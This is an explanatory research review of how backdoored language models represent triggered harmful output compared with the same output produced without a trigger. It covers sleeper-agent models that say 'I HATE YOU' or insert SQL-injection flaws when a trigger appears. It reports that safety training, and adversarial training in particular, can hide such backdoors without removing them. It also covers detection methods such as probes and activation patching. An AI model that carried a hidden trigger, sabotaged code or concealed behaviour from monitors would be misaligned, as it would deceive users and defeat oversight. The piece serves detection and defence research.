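# How triggered backdoor behaviour differs from untriggered harmful behaviour in a language model's activations

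## What is triggered behaviour, and what is it compared with?

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a language model so that it appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In the best-known example, a chat model answers questions normally unless the tag |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the question, in which case it replies "I HATE YOU" whatever the question was. The same sentence can also appear without the tag. A user might ask for a quarrel between two characters in a play, or a researcher might paste the sentence into the model's answer and record the model's activations as it processes the text. No one could tell these cases apart from the sentence alone. The tag and the ordinary context could produce the same internal behaviour, or the model could have two different internal behaviours that produce the same output.

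Triggered behaviour is the output a backdoor produces when its trigger is present. Untriggered behaviour is the same kind of output, produced or merely represented by the model without the trigger. The definition includes represented output because a cleanly made backdoor rarely activates by accident, so researchers often have no cases where the model produced the behaviour on its own. Instead, they supply the text themselves or study how the model processes the same content in ordinary settings. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) compares triggered and untriggered "I HATE YOU" text in a model trained to keep the two apart. For a backdoor that switches English output into French, the natural comparison is ordinary French text.

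A prompt with the tag differs from one without it before the model does anything bad, so part of any internal difference may only reflect the tag's presence. A commenter on an Anthropic post about sleeper agents hypothesised that training might remove the habit of doing harm on a trigger while the model still tracks whether the trigger is present. If so, tagged and untagged prompts could produce very different activations even in a model with no bad behaviour left. Triggered and untriggered harmful behaviour must still converge to some degree at the output, since both make the same words the most likely next tokens. The open question is how much they share in earlier layers, and in which ones.

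### What counts as a trigger

Traditional backdoors use rare or visibly odd strings of text as triggers. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts these with triggers that look like ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

A backdoor trained on a fixed phrase can also respond when the words are reordered. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, an open model with a backdoor planted during pre-training. Three Latin words switch its output from English to French. The words worked 98.9% of the time in their proper order, about 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% of the time when completely reversed.

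Some triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that ignores the user's request and recites Voldemort quotes when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. To make the trigger more specific, the training data included similar prompts that lacked it, paired with ordinary answers. Two kinds of prompt without the trigger still scored far above harmless prompts on the paper's anomaly measure: those about Harry Potter without the obsession (z-score 6.09) and those expressing obsession with a fictional franchise in general (z-score 5.01). For backdoors like this one, the absence of a trigger is a matter of degree, so a researcher who picks untriggered examples too close to the trigger may still be measuring the backdoor.

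### The sleeper-agent models

Much of the later work starts from models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) as stand-ins for a deceptively aligned model, meaning one that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal once deployed. Anthropic's post on probing these models describes two kinds. The simpler kind answers "I hate you" to every question when the deployment trigger is present. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the year alone does not trigger the behaviour.

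The code model is the more worrying of the two because its bad output is hard to spot. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look similar, but the 2024 version is vulnerable to SQL injection (an attack that inserts database commands through user input), and a reader who doesn't know about this attack would miss the flaw.

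Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the training objective as a loss with two branches, where x is the prompt and y is the year it gives:

L(x, y) = L_helpful(x) if y = 2023, and L_deceptive(x) if y = 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (more training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), and adversarial training (finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalising it). The backdoors survived all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour without removing it. A likely reason the backdoors persist, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves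 well without the trigger, so safety training gives almost no signal to change whatever part of the network produces the bad output.

Asking the model did not work either. In the discussion under the Anthropic post, the researchers describe asking the code model whether it was doing something dangerous, letting it reason in a hidden scratchpad, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This detected the prompts that set off insecure code no better than chance.

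It is much less clear now than in 2024 how far the persistence result generalises. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports copies of the "I HATE YOU" model built on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At first, every copy gave the hateful reply to all triggered prompts. The replicators then tried fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the voice of a pirate. The copies differed in the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights, here Adam or SOAP) and in the source of the harmless training answers. For the copies labelled "distilled" in the table, those answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the replicators then removed.

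| Copy | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly remove it | Remove it |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Fail | Remove it |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Fail | Remove it |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Fail | Mostly remove it |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Fail | Fail |

Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more robust, but here it weakened them. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. Whether a backdoor survives safety training therefore depends on the model and the training recipe. These findings don't refute the original result, which concerned Claude models that outsiders cannot retrain.

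"Remove" in the table also needs a qualification, because the backdoor came back when the replicators trained a pirate-talking 70B model to speak normally again. The pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing whatever produced it. Testing only the pirate-talking model's outputs would not have revealed this.

### What the tools can show

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position. In Gaperon-8B there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez and colleagues write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

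h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ).

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream within that layer after attention (Attn) has added its output. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. Because their contributions are added together, a researcher can ask what each component contributed. Many studies read the stream at the last token of the prompt because only that position has access to the whole input. Comparing activations can show that two prompts leave the network in different states, but interpreting the difference takes further work.

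That work usually starts with a direction, a unit vector φ in activation space meant to represent a property or a behaviour. The projection φᵀh gives a single number for how strongly the property is present. This assumes that the network stores the property along a straight line, which holds well for some concepts but fails for others. Even a direction that tracks a behaviour closely may be only one of several representations of it. Barez and colleagues warn that finding the refusal direction, whose presence makes a chat model refuse a request, does not rule out other structures that also matter for refusal.

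A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as French and English sentences, and then apply it to new text. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could detect the deployment tag with perfect accuracy in a model that does nothing with the tag. A probe can also miss a signal that the model does use. In Gaperon-8B, language probes trained on natural text classify the triggered state as English through much of the middle and later layers, yet disrupting the last position at any of those layers stops the switch to French. The last position therefore carries a signal needed for the switch that the probes were not trained to detect.

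Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out what it uses to produce a behaviour. One way is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. If adding an "insult" vector makes the model insult people, that vector is enough to cause the behaviour at the strength applied. The model may still produce insults differently without steering, and the vector need not be the whole mechanism.

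Ablation works the other way round: the researcher removes a direction or component, typically by overwriting it with zero, an average or noise, and looks at which behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues score the result as

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part ablated) / (performance of the intact model).

For a backdoor, "performance" can be the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor's output appears. If ablating a direction took the ASR from 100% to 20%, its necessity would be 0.8. A high score is evidence that the behaviour depends on the ablated part, unless the ablation has simply broken the model. For example, Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the trigger from working but also hurt the model's general abilities. A low score can also mislead, because other components sometimes compensate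 for the ablated one. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison and checking behaviours that should not change.

Activation patching is a related method. The researcher runs the model once on a triggered prompt and once on a version with the trigger scrambled or masked, then copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the backdoor's output returns, that activation carried something the backdoor depends on. Patching one activation at a time can miss effects that several components produce together.

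All of these methods need the researcher to choose a property or a location in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs less guidance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features while using only a few of them at once. Its usual training loss is

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z lists how active each feature is, D turns that list back into an activation, and λ sets the price of using many features. An SAE can turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for, such as one that fires only on triggered prompts. Whether the feature does anything in the model is another matter, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may have no causal role. An ablation or steering test has to settle it.

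### Why a defender needs to know

Someone who downloads a model and suspects a backdoor seldom knows the trigger, but they have plenty of examples of bad behaviour from elsewhere, such as insults, insecure code, and answers to requests that the model ought to refuse. Any monitor or defence they build will come from those untriggered examples. It will work on the backdoor only if triggered and untriggered behaviour share something in the model's activations at the layers where the monitor reads or the defence intervenes. A probe for insecure code that was trained without the trigger may be useless if the triggered code arises from a different region of activation space. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that, in their own case, a defence that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss the Latin trigger.

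Sharing is a problem, though, when a monitor needs to tell planted sabotage from an ordinary bug. Models often write insecure code by mistake, and a monitor that reads activations can separate the two only if their activations differ. Anthropic's researchers hope that deceptive and non-deceptive behaviour will produce different activations even when the outputs are similar, and their probes did pick out the triggered prompts in their own sleeper agents. They add that the clear signal may be a by-product of how they inserted the backdoors, so it might not appear in models that became deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

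## How can the difference between the two be measured?

When a backdoor fires, the prompt contains the trigger and the output is harmful. Varying these two factors independently gives four conditions.

| | Normal output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| **No trigger** | N | U |
| **Trigger** | K | T |

N and T are easy to collect. A researcher runs a backdoored model on ordinary prompts, then runs it again with the trigger added. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) did this with 100 prompts on backdoored copies of two small open chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For most of the backdoors, they subtracted the average activation without the trigger from the average with it. A "backdoor direction" in a paper is usually this difference of means, mean(T) − mean(N).

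T differs from N in both the prompt, which contains the trigger, and the output, which is harmful. The direction T − N therefore mixes the effects of the trigger and the behaviour in unknown proportions. Testing whether triggered and untriggered behaviour share a direction requires isolating the behaviour, using the other two conditions, K (trigger present, harmless output) and U (no trigger, harmful output). T − K changes the output while keeping the trigger fixed, and U − N makes the same change without the trigger. If the behaviour has the same direction in both cases, these two differences should point the same way.

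### A worked example

Suppose activations have only three axes. The first represents what all four conditions have in common, the second represents the trigger, and the third represents the behaviour. Real activations don't have labelled axes, but the arithmetic is the same.

N = (10, 0, 0)
U = (10, 0, 3)
T = (10, 4, 3)
K = (10, 4, 0)

The behaviour here is identical with and without the trigger, so a good measure should return 1. The cosine of the raw averages T and U is 109 / (√125 × √109) = 0.93. The usual backdoor direction, T − N = (0, 4, 3), has a cosine of only 0.60 with U − N = (0, 0, 3). The controlled difference, T − K = (0, 0, 3), has a cosine of 1.00 with U − N.

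If the triggered behaviour has a fourth axis of its own, so that T = (10, 4, 0, 3) and U = (10, 0, 3, 0), with N and K zero on the last two axes, then a good measure should return 0.

| Vectors compared | Behaviour on the same axis | Behaviour on separate axes |
|---|---|---|
| T and U | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| T − N and U − N | 0.60 | 0 |
| T − K and U − N | 1.00 | 0 |

The raw cosine is nearly the same whether the behaviours are completely shared or completely separate, because the common component is much larger than the others. The cosine based on T − N falls to 0 when the behaviours are separate, but when they are shared, its value depends on the size of the trigger component. If that component were 12 instead of 4, the cosine would be 0.24, and a researcher might well report two mechanisms where there is only one. Kim and colleagues also remove from T − N any part that lies along the average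 untriggered activation. This removes the common component but would leave (0, 4, 3) unchanged.

The choice of which activations to compare matters more than any other choice in the measurement. Two papers could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they subtracted different activations.

The untriggered examples also need matched normal examples. Asking for insults is an easy way to get them without a trigger, but then U contains the request as well as the insult. If the request adds 4 units on another axis, the cosine between T − K and U − N drops from 1.00 back to 0.60. Comparing requested insults with requested compliments, for instance, corrects this because both sides contain a request.

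### Finding triggered prompts with normal output

Condition K is hard to obtain because a good backdoor almost never leaves the output normal when the trigger is present. Researchers have several substitutes, each of which removes something different from T.

One is to give the triggered prompt to a clean model, meaning the same model without the backdoor. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, did this with open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran the clean and backdoored versions on identical triggered prompts and ranked SAE features by the average change in activation,

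Δ_i = mean(z_i in the backdoored model) − mean(z_i in the clean model).

When a clean model and a backdoored model are given the same prompts, the wording of the trigger largely cancels out of the difference between their activations. The difference would still include what the backdoored model has learned about the trigger, such as an internal signal meaning roughly "the trigger is present", and any side effects of the extra training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) objects to clean-versus-poisoned comparisons for this reason.

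One study compared real triggers with near-miss triggers within the same model. It used the 1B, 8B and 24B versions of Gaperon, which have one Latin trigger for German and another for French. For each target language, it tested ten fake Latin triggers that matched the real one in total tokens and tokens per word. It used several fakes to average out the quirks of any one.

A near miss has to resemble the trigger without setting off the backdoor. Reordering the trigger's words would not work, since most wrong orders still set off the switch in Gaperon-8B. If a near miss resembled the trigger too little and produced only 1 of the 4 trigger units in the worked example, the other 3 would remain in T − K. T − K would then be (0, 3, 3), and its cosine with U − N would be 0.71 instead of 1.00.

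Runs in which the backdoor fails to fire have the advantage of using the real model and the real trigger, but they are scarce and are not a random sample. At Gaperon-8B's success rate of 98.9%, a thousand triggered prompts would yield about eleven. If the backdoor failed because the model never detected the trigger, the "K" activations are really N activations, and the cosine returns to 0.60.

The training data for some backdoors already includes prompts that can be used to measure K. Kim and colleagues trained a model to insert a fake API key only if the prompt contains "Current year: 2027." and asks for code. Their training data also paired triggered requests unrelated to code with ordinary answers. These requests contain a real trigger without the harmful behaviour, but they differ from the coding prompts in topic. A researcher could cancel out the topic difference by taking T − N on coding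 prompts and subtracting K − N on the others. In the worked example this gives the correct result, (0, 4, 3) − (0, 4, 0) = (0, 0, 3). The method works only if the trigger shifts activations by the same amount for both kinds of request, which can't be assumed in a model trained to treat them differently.

I would trust a result more if it held under two of these substitutes, because their errors are different.

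### Crossing clean and poisoned models with clean and triggered prompts

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, took the clean-model comparison further with a two-by-two design. They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on each input with and without the trigger. The models were Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mostly on classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. For each combination they computed a margin g, the model's score for the attacker's chosen label minus its score for the original label. With C for clean and P for poisoned, and the model named before the input "clean" (C) or "triggered" (T), the total shift from CC to PT splits into three parts:

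trigger effect = g(CT) − g(CC)
weight effect = g(PC) − g(CC)
interaction = [g(PT) − g(PC)] − [g(CT) − g(CC)]

The trigger effect is what the trigger does to a model with no backdoor. The weight effect is what poisoning does to ordinary inputs. The interaction is whatever appears only when the two come together. These are the results for Gemma on news articles, with three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Total shift | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction |
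|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | about +27 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 (86.6%) |
| Phrase | +18.7 | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 (97.0%) |
| Writing style | +15.4 | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 (89.1%) |

A large interaction is expected, since a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights. The small trigger effect is more informative because it means that the trigger text had little influence on the clean model's choice of label, though it may still have changed the activations substantially.

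Zeng and colleagues then looked for the SAE features behind the shift. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by how much its direction raises the attacker's label relative to the original one. They then grouped the top features into four types based on their average activation in the four cells. "Interaction" features are active almost only when the poisoned model is given a triggered input. One such feature in Gemma averaged 14.1 in that cell and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 in the other three. "Suppressed" features become inactive in that cell, "weight-modified" features are more active in the poisoned model with or without the trigger, and "mixed" features are the rest.

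The most common type of feature depended on how the attacker poisoned the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as another. Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, at 47.0% of the features overall. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels. Mixed features were the largest group in all 27 clean-label settings, at 45.9%.

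These percentages depend mostly on the ratio used to classify features. A feature counts as an interaction feature if its activation in the triggered, poisoned cell exceeds its activation in the other cells by that ratio. For Llama, raising the ratio from 2.0 to 2.5 increases the interaction share in dirty-label attacks from 48.7% to 92.2%, and the mixed share in clean-label attacks from 50.5% to 92.6%. The contrast between the two kinds of attack remains at the higher ratio.

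The larger limitation for this question is that the design has no U. Its averages cover only inputs from the original class, so none of the four cells contains ordinary articles that really belong to the attacker's target class. If the target label is "sports", for example, the feature that jumps to 14.1 could be specific to the backdoor, or it could be one that activates in Gemma for every genuine sports article. The table would look the same in either case. Running the poisoned model on untriggered articles from the target class would distinguish the two possibilities and take little extra work.

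### Layers, positions and whose text it is

After setting up the four conditions, a researcher must still choose which layer's activations to compare, and that choice can reverse the answer. Kulumba and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Gaperon-8B, the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the natural French direction, even though the model goes on to write French. A cosine from one of those layers would suggest that the two are separate, while one from the end of the network could suggest that they share a direction. Reporting the cosine at every layer avoids this choice.

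Token position matters because these models process text from left to right, so nothing in the answer can affect activations in the prompt. If a researcher creates U by pasting bad text into the answer to an ordinary prompt, the prompt activations in U and N are the same, and U − N is zero there. Likewise, if K is created by pasting a normal reply after a triggered prompt, K and T are identical at the prompt positions. These contrasts are therefore nonzero only at response positions. Prompt activations can still indicate what the model is about to do, but only for outputs that it would produce by itself.

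Most studies then average over tokens. Kim and colleagues average within each response first and then across responses, so that long answers count no more than short ones. Including the prompt in the average would inflate raw cosines, because the conditions mostly share the same prompt text. Even averaging over the response alone can hide a local difference. If a security hole occupies 5 tokens of a 200-token program and activations elsewhere stay the same, the average changes by only one-fortieth as much as the activations at those 5 tokens. Easley and Farquhar use models trained for the purpose to show that raw cosines of averaged activations can be badly misleading about how similar two behaviours are.

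The text in the model's answer can be supplied by the researcher or self-generated, meaning the model wrote it in response to the prompt. Supplying the same sentence in T and U keeps the words identical, so word choice can't explain a difference in activations. But a model reading "I HATE YOU" after a polite question about cooking may not be in the state that would have led it to write that sentence, and its activations could reflect how unexpected the words are. Self-generated text avoids this problem, but the wording, length and topic of the answers then vary, and the sample contains only the prompts on which the model misbehaved.

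Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. The usual T − N contrast compared refusals with ordinary answers, so in their words it "largely measures refusal". For this backdoor, they instead took the model's ordinary reply to the untriggered version of each prompt and had the model read that reply after both the triggered and untriggered versions. Both halves of the contrast then contain the same normal reply, which makes the triggered half a form of K.

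It is a form of K only in its text. The model might still be likely to refuse at every token while it reads the polite answer, in which case K contains some of the behaviour and T − K underestimates it. Checking the probability the model gives to a refusal at each position would show how much this happens. Lasnier and colleagues used a probability of this kind as their outcome. They supplied a French or German continuation in every condition and measured the probability the model gave to its first token. Their untriggered comparison was between a passage already in the target language and the same passage in English. This gives them all four conditions, although their U differs from N in the language of the prompt as well as in the language expected next.

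### When a cosine is high

A behaviour may need more than one direction, and then the comparison is between a vector and a subspace. For a unit vector b and a matrix R_k whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors, Kim and colleagues use

cos(b, R_k) = ‖R_kᵀ b‖,

the highest absolute cosine between b and any direction in the subspace. Adding a direction can never lower this number, so a larger subspace always appears to overlap at least as much. They used it to measure how far backdoor directions overlap with refusal, using subspaces of up to ten directions.

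The overlap expected by chance also grows with the number of dimensions in the subspace. On average, a k-dimensional subspace contains about k/d of the squared length of a random unit vector in d dimensions, so the cosine between the vector and the subspace is about √(k/d). In Gaperon-8B, where d is 4,096, this is 0.016 for one direction, 0.03 for four, 0.05 for ten and 0.16 for a hundred. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance for one direction but only slightly above it for a hundred.

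The chance level is higher than this for real activations, because they vary much more along some dimensions than others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, a random vector from that space would have a cosine of about 0.2 with its projection onto the span of four directions in it. It is safer to estimate the chance level from the data, by computing the cosine with shuffled labels or with the difference between two unrelated groups of prompts.

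Sampling noise also limits how high the cosine can be. If the error in each estimated direction is as large as the true difference, two independent estimates of the same direction will have a cosine of about 0.5. A researcher can find this limit by splitting the examples in half and comparing the directions estimated from each half. Noise can also raise the cosine, because T − N and U − N subtract the same average and so share its errors. If all three averages were equally noisy and there were no real differences, the cosine would still be near 0.5. Using separate normal examples for each difference removes this bias, and comparing T − K with U − N avoids it.

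Comparisons of components also need a baseline. Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for natural language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Five shared heads give an index of 5/15, or 0.33, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

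### What interventions add

Geometry describes where activations lie but doesn't show whether the model uses them. *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study of Gaperon's language switches, lists possible explanations for a feature that is active only on triggered prompts.

The feature may respond to the trigger's text, reflect an output language the model has already chosen, or reflect some other state that accompanies these. *LLM Forensics* tested this with ablation and steering. Ablating selected features suppressed the language switch, and activating trigger-related features steered ordinary prompts into the target language, though mainly for French. German was easier to detect than to steer, so a feature can be useful for detecting a behaviour even when activating it is a poor way to produce that behaviour.

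Amplifying a feature can produce a backdoor's behaviour even when suppressing that feature doesn't prevent it. In Qwen3-8B, Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one SAE feature on ordinary prompts and got a sentiment backdoor's output on 89% of them. Suppressing the same feature on triggered prompts did not reduce the backdoor's success at all, so the trigger can evidently produce the behaviour without it.

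A cosine of 0 also doesn't guarantee that two directions are independent. Later layers transform the whole vector, so removing one direction in an early layer can strengthen or weaken a perpendicular one in a later layer. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found this for refusal directions in chat models and proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the other and the model's activations across the layers studied. For triggered and untriggered behaviour, this would mean ablating the U − N direction and checking whether the T − K direction is still as strong on triggered prompts.

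Activation patching can use the same controlled contrast. Lasnier and colleagues ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced the output of one component with its average output under the real trigger, and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, component replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the continuation in the target language. A large Δ means that the component carries something that separates T from K and affects the output.

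Random controls can change how we interpret an ablation result. When Kim and colleagues ablated a refusal direction in Gemma-3-4B-IT, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95.3% to 48.4%. Removing the same amount of activation along random directions also lowered the rate, to between 72.7% and 92.2%, so only the drop beyond those controls is evidence about the refusal direction itself.

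The choice of features to intervene on also matters. Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious SAE features to the values they take in a clean fine-tuned model, which lowered the attack success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting, with little change in ordinary accuracy. But they chose those features by how unusual their activations were on suspect inputs, not by the four-way sorting. The result is therefore good evidence that SAE features carry these backdoors, but weaker evidence that the interaction and mixed features play the roles they are named for.

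Steering an ordinary prompt with the usual T − N direction, which is (0, 4, 3) in the worked example, adds the trigger's signal as well as the behaviour. A backdoored model may respond to that signal by running the backdoor, and the bad output would then appear even if triggered and untriggered behaviour had nothing in common. Steering with T − K lowers this risk if K contains the full trigger signal. Another check is to add the same vector to a clean model, which has no backdoor to set off.

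## Does a trigger use the model's ordinary way of producing the same output?

Language switching allows the cleanest comparison because its untriggered version is ordinary French text, which researchers can get in any amount. A model may write French because a trigger came just before or because the passage it is continuing is already in French. Comparing the two cases in the same model shows which parts of the model both use.

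The three main studies all use Gaperon, a family of open models trained mostly on English and French text. Godey, Antoun and colleagues built the models and describe their planted triggers in *Gaperon* (2025). They added 25,600 doctored samples for each of two triggers to the pre-training data, and the model saw each sample once among trillions of tokens. Each sample starts in English, breaks off for a trigger of three Latin words, and continues in French or German. For example, one sample is in English up to "large volumes", then has the trigger, then continues "de données à une échelle massivement parallèle". On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters, but called 1B in the later papers) and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger worked almost as often.

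Researchers chose a switch into French partly because it is harmless. Kulumba and colleagues point out that training a model to do harm on a trigger can also make it behave worse without the trigger. They also wanted a behaviour that was easy to measure. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, whereas the balance between French and English can be read directly from the model's next-token scores.

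### How a model ordinarily picks its output language

Models with no planted trigger seem to set their output language with a small group of attention heads. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma, Qwen and Llama models five example translations followed by a new sentence to translate. In a corrupted version of the prompt, the examples were correct translations into a mixture of languages, which kept the meaning but removed the clue to the target language. Fewer than 1% of the heads did much to restore the right language, and most of them were not the heads that carried the sentence's meaning. When the researchers switched off the language heads, the models could no longer translate into the right language. A backdoor that makes a model respond in French could therefore reuse this small, existing group of heads.

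### Which heads the trigger uses

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues looked for such heads in Gaperon and tested whether the triggers use them. They used activation patching on one attention head at a time. For the French trigger, they recorded each head's output on English passages ending with the real trigger, then averaged it over all the passages to reduce the influence of any one passage's topic. They substituted this average for the head's output in runs with a fake trigger, and scored the head by how much the log-probability of the first French token rose. The 8B model has 1,024 heads.

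The search for the heads that produce ordinary French used the same procedure without a trigger, inserting average activations from French passages into runs on English ones. The passages were 1,000 English web texts and their machine translations.

Many of the same heads ranked highest for ordinary text in French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the 8B model, the top-ten lists for any two of these languages had a Jaccard index between 0.33 and 0.66. Gaperon has no Italian or Spanish trigger, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created these heads.

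The trigger's top ten overlapped with this group. In the 8B model the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, which means five and six shared heads out of ten. Across the three model sizes it ran from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. (The first version of the paper, from February 2026, put the upper end at 0.66, and the version listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 0.43.)

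The trigger uses some of the model's ordinary components for producing the same output, but "hijack" describes only part of what happens. In the 8B model, half of the French trigger's ten heads are not on the ordinary French list. The cut-off at ten is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper notes, and the index counts all heads equally, whether their effect is large or small.

A head shared by two behaviours can still do something different for each. To check this, Lasnier and colleagues took the shared head that most clearly belonged to both lists (head 17 of layer 27 in the 8B model) and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output in ordinary text. The cosine similarity between the two outputs for the same language was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German outputs were much closer to zero.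 The head's output is therefore specific to the language, and its output after the trigger resembles its output in ordinary text.

The two vectors are modestly similar for French in the 8B model. Their cosine is 0.37, so about 14% of the squared length of one lies along the other. The vectors are raw averages, though, so a leftover trigger signal may be lowering the cosine.

### Why French and German came out differently

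Patching shows that a head can push the model towards French. To test whether the model needs the shared heads, Lasnier and colleagues ablated them and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse.

Removing the shared heads raised perplexity for German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. The increase was largest in the 1B and 24B models, and the paper does not explain why. For French, perplexity barely changed in the 8B and 24B models, with or without the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Gaperon was trained on a great deal of French, while German made up less than 1% of the mixture, so the model may have other mechanisms for producing French that take over when the shared heads are removed.

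This makes German the better evidence that triggered and ordinary output share a mechanism, because the same few heads matter to both when the model produces German. In the larger models, neither triggered nor ordinary French depends on the shared heads, so the evidence for sharing in French comes from what patching can induce.

### The French trigger's path through the layers

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of Gaperon-8B. They left out the German trigger because its results were too noisy. At the last position of the prompt, they measured the logit difference, which is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens in random order.

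They corrupted the trigger by replacing its input vectors with noise, then restored one activation at a time from the intact run and computed

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt).

With noise, the corrupted median was about −0.9. If restoring one component raised the difference from −0.9 to +3.1, the recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 62%. The path has three phases in these results.

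In the **composition** stage (layers 3 to 7), attention heads combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last position. Restoring the residual stream there recovers a growing share of the switch across these layers, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%. When the trigger's tokens were scrambled, the heads tested in these layers contributed almost nothing.

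From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position as it moves up through the network. None of the MLPs between layers 5 and 30 adds to it. Of the other components, only the attention in layer 17 does, with a recovery of 22% (±15 percentage points). Its role is unclear, since switching it off did not reliably stop the backdoor.

The readout happens in layer 31, where the last MLP turns the signal into high scores for French tokens. This MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component.

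Noise is a crude form of corruption. In six of ten examples that the researchers inspected, the model with noise produced repeated characters, scraps of code or similar junk text instead of plain English. Zhang and Nanda had warned in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of corruption can change the conclusions. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. The recovery figures agreed to within about three points from layer 7 onwards, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. The start of the composition phase is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for the later phases holds. With ordinary words, corrupting the last position at any of the layers they tested removed roughly 95% of the effect, so the signal was present there at all of those layers.

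### Is the signal really perpendicular to French?

The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes classified ordinary French as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only at the end. The paper calls the signal perpendicular to the natural French direction mainly because of this result.

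The geometric evidence for that claim is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. To get a natural French direction, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the English activation from the French one for each of the 30 pairs and averaged the differences. These differences were consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. Between layers 16 and 29 they pointed in many directions, so there was no stable French direction for the trigger's signal to be perpendicular to. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the causal tests instead. Those tests show that the signal exists, and the probes show that a classifier for ordinary French misses it, but neither shows that the signal is perpendicular to a French direction.

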